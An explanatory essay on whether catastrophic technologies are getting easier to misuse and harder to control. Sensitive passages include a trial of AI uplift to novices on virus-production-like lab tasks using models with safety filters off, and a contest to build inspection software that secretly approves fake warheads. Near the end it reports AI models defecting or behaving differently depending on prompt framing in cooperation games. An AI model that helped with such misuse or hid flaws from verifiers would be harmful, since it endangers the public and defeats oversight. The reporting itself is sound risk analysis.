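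Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of training the most expensive AI models had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or roughly 80-fold every five years. At that rate, fewer and fewer developers can afford to compete at the frontier. But once somebody has reached a capability, its price falls quickly. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 had fallen more than 280-fold in about two years.

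AI models that anyone can download are also close behind the most capable ones. Epoch AI estimated the lag at about a year in 2024 and, using a different measure, about three months in 2025. Those figures may be out of date, but even a year would be short compared with the decades over which nuclear weapons spread.

A pact to slow frontier AI development might need only a few signatories, and rising training costs could keep that number small. Controlling what last year's models can do would require a pact that covers almost anyone with suitable computers. If a capability is dangerous in the hands of ordinary users, the leading developers are in the best position to stop it, but they have to act before others can copy it.

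### A laboratory trial with novices

AI could also increase the number of dangerous actors by teaching skills that used to take years to learn. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest public trial of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

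The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without a teacher on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a type of virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. The judges did not know which group had produced each sample.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
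|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Grew cells successfully | 55% | 69% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, although the result for growing cells came close. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps, even when they did not finish.

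An increase of this size would matter in the arithmetic above, but it would not transform the risk. If 1,000 people each had a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, multiplying that chance by 1.4 would raise the total yearly risk from 1% to 1.4%, and multiplying it by 2.62 would raise it to 2.6%. The danger would be larger if AI persuaded many more people that an attempt was worth making, which the trial did not study.

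The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had assumed that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few in either group did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials, equipping a laboratory and joining the separate steps.

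*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that, on tasks done only on computers, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. A natural explanation for why AI helped more here than in the laboratory trial is that laboratory work needs practical know-how that text can't convey. The trial's participants seemed to agree, since both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

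Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had also often given wrong answers, such as recommending the wrong pieces of DNA. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. If wrong answers held the novices back, newer models may help them more, and the trial's result will soon be out of date. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak protection anyway, because the simplest misuse of biology requires only basic laboratory skills. But more accurate advice may not be enough for novices to complete an experiment, and no published trial has tested novices using 2026 models in a laboratory.

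### Is there a trend?

The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive. He had seen no data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs, aircraft or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse and had looked for a strong trend in damage by small actors without finding one.

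Some evidence supports Kelly's claim. In 2015 a co-pilot deliberately crashed a Germanwings airliner and killed 149 other people, but an arsonist in a crowded wooden city could once have killed as many. Weapons that can kill far more have mostly needed large teams to build and maintain them. One reader of Hanson's post replied that thieves don't have to do that work. A stolen weapon could therefore let someone kill far more people without a large team, and so could a stolen AI model, which is much easier to move.

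Past data can't settle the matter, because in the urn model the danger arrives suddenly. A chart of deaths caused by individuals would have looked flat until the discovery of easy nukes. This reply protects the hypothesis but makes it very hard to test. Nielsen accepts that it can't be tested in the usual way and suggests judging its plausibility from what science has already revealed. For example, a few decades before Hiroshima, hardly anyone suspected that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city when brought together.

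Nielsen also describes a rival view, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are. He thinks many people who work on technology assume this without arguing for it. Hanson's objection supports the conclusion that the number of people able to cause a catastrophe has not been rising steadily, but that number could still rise suddenly.

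Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Policy built around extreme and unlikely disasters may go wrong, particularly when stronger government could itself cause extreme disasters.

### Defences can become cheaper too

The danger of a technology depends on a society's defenses against it. Nielsen gives the example of fire, which is much less dangerous in a society with fire-resistant materials, fire brigades and building codes. Similarly, a germ that could devastate one population may do little harm to another that has immunity or a vaccine.

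In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when attackers and defenders both have more to spend, the extra resources can favour attackers at first and defenders later. For example, when both armies are small, an invader can slip through gaps in a long frontier, but once both are large enough, the defender can guard all of it.

Software can follow the same pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and attackers and defenders have equally good tools for finding them. The defenders repair every flaw they find, but the attackers need only one that the defenders missed.

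| Chance that each side's tools find a given flaw | Chance that attackers have a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10% |
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 10% |

Better tools make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. This suggests that a period of growing danger need not last forever, but the example assumes that users install every patch immediately, and many don't.

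Defence is harder in biology than in software. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. AI is helping to design vaccines. Cara (2026), in *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working*, reports that a vaccine designed with AI at the University of Cambridge appeared safe in a small early trial and produced an immune response to several coronaviruses. Researchers have not yet shown that it prevents disease. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and stop AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab has £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic.

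The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* argues for faster progress on the grounds that one technology may be an antidote to another. Its example is an urn containing one black ball, which represents a catastrophic technology, and one white ball that makes the black one harmless. People who draw one ball at a time have a 50% chance of drawing the black one first, but they are safe if they draw both together. The essay concludes that a world with more inventors working at once is more likely to have the antidote in time.

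That works only if every dangerous invention has an antidote that people can use as soon as somebody discovers it. Bostrom doubts that any protection against nuclear weapons is possible. He prefers "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. The essay replies that bans fall mostly on law-abiding users. If governments banned a cheaper laser method of enriching uranium, for instance, power companies would obey and North Korea would not. This is a good argument against a poorly targeted ban, but a method that nobody has perfected is harder for North Korea to copy.

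### Guarding scarce inputs

If a dangerous project needs something rare, governments can control the rare thing and leave most people alone. This is largely how they have limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Nielsen recounts that Ted Taylor, an American bomb designer, thought a crude weapon would be alarmingly simple to make for anyone who already had the plutonium.

Bostrom suggests treating synthetic DNA in a similar way. A few closely monitored companies would make it to order, and the public could not buy synthesis machines. By late 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which won tempered praise from biosecurity experts, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Advanced AI chips are another scarce input, at least for training new models.

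Such controls can greatly reduce the number of parties that must cooperate. Suppose 10,000 people could misuse a technology but only 50 companies sell what they need. If all 50 check their customers and catch 90% of dangerous orders, a 1% yearly risk falls to about 0.1%. But an attacker will look for a company that doesn't check. If each company independently has a 95% chance of checking reliably, there is only about an 8% chance that all 50 do, so governments would have to inspect the suppliers too.

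Controlling materials fails when they are already widely available, as with the glass and batteries in Bostrom's thought experiment. It also becomes less effective if new methods need less of a scarce material or let people make it at home. RAND therefore recommends several layers of protection against AI-assisted weapons, including limits on access, checks on materials, detection of misuse and deterrence.

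### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom thinks the only general protection against a Type-1 technology with common ingredients would be policing that could stop almost any attempt to use it. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to officers, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1% of world output.

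False accusations would be a bigger problem than cost. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would mean at least 8,000 people worldwide. If there were 8,000 and the system wrongly accused one innocent person in 1,000, it would accuse about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real threat. Bostrom expects that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public would accept locking up 100 innocent people for each plotter. To reach that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse only one innocent person in 10,000.

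He also acknowledges that such a system could protect dictators from rebellion and make people afraid to hold unpopular views. Under a world government, there would also be a risk that one bad ideology could take control and allow no alternative. *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. States have killed enormous numbers of their own people through massacres and famines, and a government that had to control everyone would have strong reasons to crush dissent.

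One reader pointed out in a reply to the essay that Bostrom calls continuous surveillance necessary only against one kind of catastrophic technology, a biological weapon so powerful that one malicious use could kill billions. More generally, he concludes only that the possibility of a vulnerable world gives people one reason to strengthen policing and global governance, which they must weigh against the dangers of doing so. This conclusion is easier to accept, but it leaves open how much surveillance a merely possible threat would justify.

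Nielsen asks whether people could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic plans while protecting people's liberties at least as well as they are protected now. He observes that past systems mostly served the governments that ran them, with little outside oversight, so better designs may be possible. Bostrom similarly suggests requiring several independent bodies to agree before anyone can see the recordings. Neither has shown that such safeguards would survive a government determined to remove them.

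Policing individuals would still require agreement between states. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that refused to monitor its laboratories would endanger all the others. If each of the United Nations' 193 members were independently 99% likely to police its own people well enough, the chance that all of them did so would be about 14%.

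## Whether monitoring, reaction time and safety spending keep pace

A government would be more willing to police its own laboratories if it could check that other governments were policing theirs. But foreign inspectors also learn things they weren't sent to check, which is partly why rivals rarely limit their weapons.

### The trade-off in inspections

The world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that they fail to do so because they refuse to let in inspectors, who would learn things that would help an attacker. They consider the usual explanation, that each rival fears the other will cheat, incomplete because a country can prove its honesty by allowing inspections.

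In their model, inspections must catch enough cheating to deter it, but they must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement.

A simplified example shows how the requirements can conflict. Suppose A inspects B, and t is the chance that inspectors catch a violation. B gains 3 by cheating undetected and loses 2 if caught, so cheating is worth 3(1 − t) − 2t, which falls to zero when t is 60%. A gets 5 from keeping the agreement and 2 + 4t from breaking it and using what the inspectors learned. The payoff from breaking it rises with t because more thorough inspectors also see more secrets, and it reaches 5 when t is 75%. Neither side therefore gains by breaking the agreement when t is between 60% and 75%.

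| | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| More secrets near the weapons (2 + 6t) | 60% | 50% | No |
| Cheating gains 8 instead of 3 | 80% | 75% | No |

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections exposed no other secrets, some agreement would always be possible, however quickly B could arm and however slowly A could respond. With perfect inspections, A would learn of a violation at once and respond just as it would have without an agreement. A would be no worse off for having tried an agreement, and both sides would save money for as long as it lasted. In this model, a fast-moving technology can rule out arms control only if inspections are dangerous.

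### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was supposed to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. By 1996 it had suspended its weapons programmes, but it planned to resume them once sanctions ended, and it still obstructed inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to enter the palaces where he lived. The United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials mostly took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

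Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspectors, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could watch. Limits on armies and aircraft were harder to check, because conscripts could swell an army quickly and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Only inspectors could have checked those limits, and Britain refused to admit them. It feared they would reveal how low its stocks of war material had run, and that France would then stop believing its promise of help against Germany. The United States worried about what Japan might learn from inspections about American defences in the Philippines.

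In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then concluded that it could not accept the same inspections at home. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 provided for more limited inspections. At one factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of legal ones. Soviet leaders had dropped their opposition to inspections because they had decided that their generals' secrecy mostly protected waste and incompetence.

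Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. That shows how much was at stake, but not how much easier inspection would have saved. The main objection, made in Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is that enforcement matters only if both sides are open to a deal. Stalin may never have been open to one. Politics can also change what a government is willing to reveal. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), changes of leader and social unrest can open the way to arms control.

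The trade-off still explains some refusals of inspection better than bad faith does. Saddam Hussein had no weapons to hide, and his reason for refusing was similar to the one President Putin gave for barring American inspectors in 2023, the war in Ukraine, although Putin's was a convenient excuse.

### When civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart

Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, so dual use alone can't explain why states limit some technologies and not others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) therefore considers how easily outsiders can tell the two uses apart, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy.

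In the example above, each property affects a different threshold. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need more access to catch the same share of violations. If the technology is used everywhere, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. An agreement is least likely when both are true.

A weapons technology is easier to monitor when its military use is distinct from civilian use and inspectors can check it without seeing much else. A missile silo meets both conditions. Uranium enrichment can serve either use, but it happens at a few plants, so inspectors can watch it without inspecting the whole economy. Frontier AI is difficult in both respects, because its chips have many civilian uses and a thorough inspection might expose trade secrets as well as military software.

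This supports the claim that coordination grows harder over time only if dangerous technologies are becoming more general in their uses. AI fits that pattern, but aircraft already had general uses in the 1930s, and intercontinental missiles came later and were easier to limit. The difficulty of limiting a technology therefore depends more on what kind it is than on when it appeared.

### Whether better sensors help

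Sensors help most when they make on-site inspections unnecessary. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree to freeze their missile forces. They succeeded in 1972, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to satellites. Air-sampling stations likewise detected illegal CFC-11 without access to Chinese factories.

A sensor that reveals less can also make it safer to admit inspectors. If a yes-or-no instrument reduces the value of exploiting an inspection from 2 + 6t to 2 + 4t, the second row of the table reverts to the first. Methods for checking AI training runs without copying the model have the same purpose.

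But a device that reveals too much makes agreement harder. Suppose inspectors' instruments also help them locate mobile missile launchers, which survive by staying hidden. If that raises the value of exploitation to 2 + 10t, B can safely allow only 30% detection, half of what A needs. Better satellites can have a similar effect even without a treaty, by making hidden forces vulnerable and giving their owner a reason to conceal more.

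Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether a country was complying. Both sides would have to trust it, and a threatened government might reasonably refuse, given how the CIA used inspection teams in Iraq.

Technical progress therefore makes monitoring easier only if engineers improve the detection of banned activity faster than the collection of other information. Governments could pay for more work on detection, as the United States did with the factory sensor, but their intelligence agencies have good reasons to want better collection.

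### Von Neumann's argument about speed

Good monitoring is of limited use to a government that can't respond in time. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the atomic bomb, argued that technology was outgrowing the political units that had to manage it, and called the world "undersized and underorganized". He reasoned that human reactions and habits change little, so people had mostly used faster machines to act over larger areas in the same time. Until the early twentieth century, states could absorb the resulting strains by spreading into new territory and joining into larger units. By 1955 the reach of technology was approaching the size of the Earth, leaving them no room to expand.

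If a government needs 12 hours to decide how to answer an attack, an army marching without rest at 4 kilometres an hour would advance 48 kilometres before it decides. A bomber flying at 800 kilometres an hour could travel 9,600 kilometres, almost a quarter of the way around the world. A large country could once lose a battle at its border and still have time to think, but its size no longer protects it in this way when an attack can reach every city before the government decides.

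Von Neumann did not think banning dangerous technologies would solve the problem, because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related. He put his hope in patience, flexibility and day-to-day judgement.

The best reply to him is the history of the weapons he feared. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had missiles on submarines, each could retaliate after an attack landed, so neither had to decide before then. Technology had restored some of the decision time it had taken away. The ozone treaty also shows that independent countries can manage a global problem without merging into a larger state. But CFCs did their damage over decades, and nobody has yet found a way to restore decision time for AI as submarines did for nuclear weapons.

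### Treaty time and AI time

Negotiators can also fall behind a technology while they discuss it. For AI, METR's time horizon offers a rough way to compare the pace of negotiation with the pace of the technology. It measures the length of task, by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that this figure had doubled about every three months since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time at just over four months for a stricter version with an 80% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, METR's 50% figure doubled about every seven months.

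The table applies two of these rates to the length of past negotiations.

| Negotiation | Duration | Increase at a doubling every four months | Increase at a doubling every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, 2009–10 | About 1 year | 8 times | 3 times |
| SALT I, 1969–72, or from the Vienna ozone treaty to Montreal, 1985–87 | 2½ years | About 180 times | About 20 times |
| Partial test ban, 1958–63 | 5 years | About 33,000 times | About 380 times |

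The last row is not a reliable forecast. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that level by the spring. Being able to handle tasks 180 times as long also does not make a model 180 times as dangerous.

Epoch AI's general index of capability has risen more steadily, by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to its September 2026 analysis. At that rate, it would rise about 35 points during a negotiation as long as SALT I. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a score of 125.8, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives OpenAI's September 2026 model 167. Even on this steadier measure, the index could rise by most of the roughly 41-point gap between those models during such a negotiation.

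In the preliminary paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) lists time scale as one of eight ways AI compares badly with the weapons that earlier treaties limited. He points to the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. Countries at war rarely give up a weapon they need, so the example is weak evidence of how rivals behave in peacetime.

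Much of the time in the table was also spent waiting for politics to change. Negotiators finished the test ban in ten days once Khrushchev had accepted a partial one. An agreement can include a way to keep up, as the Montreal Protocol did by letting its members speed up cuts without ratifying a new treaty. Some rules, such as a 60-day wait before using a new model in research, need little revision because they don't depend on how capable the model is.

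Companies could slow their research to give diplomats more time, but a modest slowdown buys less than it seems to. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for the delay when research resources keep growing. Suppose those resources double every year, progress is proportional to the resources in use, and companies would reach some milestone in two years. If they devote only half the usual share to research, they reach it in

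log₂(1 + 2 × (2² − 1)) = 2.8 years.

Resources double each year, so halving research's share of them delays the milestone by about ten months, not two years, and can never delay any milestone by more than a year. A delay of two and a half years, the time SALT I took to negotiate, would require cutting research to about 14% of its usual share. Limiting the growth of resources could cause a longer delay.

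### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

Economic growth makes dangerous technologies possible, but it also funds protection against them. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025, updated January 2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner examine which effect is stronger. Aschenbrenner has also argued for an American lead in AI.

State risk comes from living with a technology, such as a nuclear arsenal, and continues each year even if invention stops. Transition risk comes from developing something new. Faster progress can reduce total state risk by bringing remedies sooner. If the state risk is 1% a year, inventing a remedy after 25 years instead of 50 cuts the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 22%. Faster progress does not shorten exposure to transition risk, and it can increase that risk if haste makes each new step more dangerous.

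Policy enters the model through a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses how much consumption to give up for safety. The hazard, or yearly rate of catastrophe, has the form

hazard = h₀ × A^α × x^β.

Here A is the level of technology, x is the share of potential output that society consumes, and the remaining share, 1 − x, goes to safety. The constant h₀ sets the scale of the danger, α measures how strongly technology raises it, and β measures how strongly consuming a smaller share lowers it.

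Suppose technology doubles but people keep their consumption constant, so that x halves. The hazard is then multiplied by 2^α/2^β. If α is 1 and β is 2, the hazard falls by half. If β were smaller than α, the hazard would rise even though all the new wealth was spent on safety.

The planner must also want to spend enough on safety. In the simplest version, this happens only if doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra unit by more than half, which means that the parameter γ is greater than 1. If β is also greater than α, the hazard eventually falls as technology advances, but it first rises while people are poor and value extra consumption more than safety. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern in which pollution rises and then falls as countries grow richer.

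The next table uses α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, a constant value of the future, and a hazard of 1% when safety spending begins. The last column is also for a world divided among ten identical governments, each of which causes a tenth of the danger and counts only the harm to its own people.

| Technology | Share the planner spends on safety | Consumption under the planner | Hazard under one planner | Hazard under ten governments |
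|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 8 | 75% | 2 | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| 64 | 94% | 4 | 0.25% | 1.2% |

With technology growing at 2% a year, the single planner's world has about a 22% chance of surviving indefinitely from the point at which safety spending begins. At 4% growth the chance is 47%, because people pass through the dangerous period faster. With ten separate governments and 2% growth, the chance is below 1%. The hazard still falls eventually, but it peaks higher and later because each government leaves most of the safety spending to the others.

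These numbers are only illustrations, but they show how much the result depends on coordination. The planner acts for everyone, has no rivals, and ends up spending most of the world's output on safety, which no government has come close to doing. *Existential Risk and Growth* acknowledges in the abstract of its 2024 version that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse its favourable view of acceleration.

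The latest version gives only qualified support for acceleration. It finds that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and may be high. Faster growth increases consumption and reduces risk up to that rate, but beyond it there is a trade-off between consumption and safety.

The philosopher David Thorstad objected to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version because it made consumption the source of the danger, according to a summary of his *High Risk, Low Reward*. He thought the worst risks came from technology, which a richer society might keep developing. In the newer hazard function, technology can raise the danger directly, which addresses part of this objection, but the function still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce that danger enough.

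*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that standard economic models predict that wealth shifts priorities, and that the data seem consistent with this. But in a discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader of an early draft pointed out that fear of conquest can drive spending on dangerous technology no matter how rich people are. This is the more serious problem for AI, where companies and governments fear falling behind.

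Faster safety research would not remove the coordination problem either. In one version of Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. More safety spending reduces the danger but does not by itself give either firm a reason to trust its rival.

### Technology that helps rivals agree

New technology may also provide better ways to reach agreements. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* begins with the spread of farming. Early farmers were often worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming supported more people, who could take more land. The hunter-gatherers had to move, die or start farming. Stone Age people had no means of agreeing worldwide to stop farming. In that respect, coordination has become easier.

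Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why rivals still fail to agree. One reason is private information. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. If both know that one has a 60% chance of winning, that country expects 50 from fighting and the other expects 30, so both do better by dividing the territory 60 to 40. But if each has secret reasons to think its own chance is 70%, each expects 60 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much.

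Countries could share their secrets, but this might help an enemy, as inspections could. Assadi suggests that cryptography might one day let a government prove a fact about its forces without revealing anything else. If someone invents reliable lie detectors, they could show whether a leader's threat is sincere.

The other reason is commitment, because a country that receives 60% of the territory may grow stronger and demand the rest. Like Tan, Assadi considers deposits that a party would forfeit by breaking its promise. More speculatively, rivals could jointly build "treaty bots", machines that would enforce an agreement without taking orders from either side.

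He also explains why nobody should count on such machines. In a 2015 contest, programmers had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest but secretly approved fakes. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a warhead. If experts can hide a flaw in a short program, two hostile governments have good reason to distrust a complicated AI that they built together. Assadi also doubts the common idea that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by reading one another's code, because a large neural network may be no easier for another AI to understand than a brain is for a person.

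Ilia Shumailov and colleagues at Google and elsewhere made a more modest proposal in 2025. A capable AI model would run in a sealed system, examine both sides' private data, answer only the question they had agreed on, and retain nothing else. In arms control, the model could serve as Coe and Vaynman's third-party inspector, and it would be easier to prevent from leaking secrets than a human inspector. Both sides would still have to trust whoever trained the model and built the system.

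AI has had some success helping people with ordinary disagreements. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked a language model to write statements that groups of British people with different political views could accept. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. But unlike armed rivals, the participants had little reason to hide their real positions.

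### How AI systems play these games

If governments let AI systems advise them or negotiate for them, the systems' choices will matter too. Cobben and colleagues tested such choices in the current version of GT-HarmBench. They matched AI risks to simple games, then had GPT-5.1 turn the risks into 1,535 dangerous situations. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision.

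Fifteen models each played both sides, without seeing the other side's choice. The researchers counted how often the models chose what was best for both sides together.

| Game | Average | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 47% | 98%, Claude 4.5 Opus | 2%, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Stag hunt | 57% | 85%, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B | 20%, Grok 4.1 Fast |
| Chicken | 77% | 92%, Claude 4.5 Opus | 36%, Qwen3 8B |
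| All six games | 61% | 87%, Claude 4.5 Opus | 33%, Qwen3 30B |

More capable models did not consistently do better. The wording also mattered a great deal. When the researchers removed the story from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models chose the self-interested option about 91% of the time. An AI that looks cooperative in a vivid scenario may therefore behave differently when an official gives it a table of payoffs.

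Cobben and colleagues then tried five remedies on six of the models by adding a description of each to the prompt. A trusted mediator who privately advised both players worked best, raising the average from 62% to 93%. Binding contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points. In Chicken, the share of games that ended in a crash rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. The models often drove straight ahead when told that the other side would swerve.

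The mediator's success is encouraging, but it doesn't show that AI can solve the problems Assadi describes. The players were told what each outcome was worth, so neither had to discover the other's secrets. Advice alone also doesn't change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, so models that cooperated were acting against their own side's immediate interest. A government could instruct its AI to ignore the mediator. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may choose differently.

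Testing a model against a copy of itself also doesn't show the risk of facing a less cooperative opponent. When different models played each other, scores fell by 6 points on average, with most of the loss falling on the most cooperative models. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, if a system that holds back 98% of the time played one that holds back 2% of the time, the first would average about 1.1 and the second 3.9. A government choosing a negotiator on those results would have a reason to pick the less cooperative system, unless it could first agree with its rival on which systems both would use.
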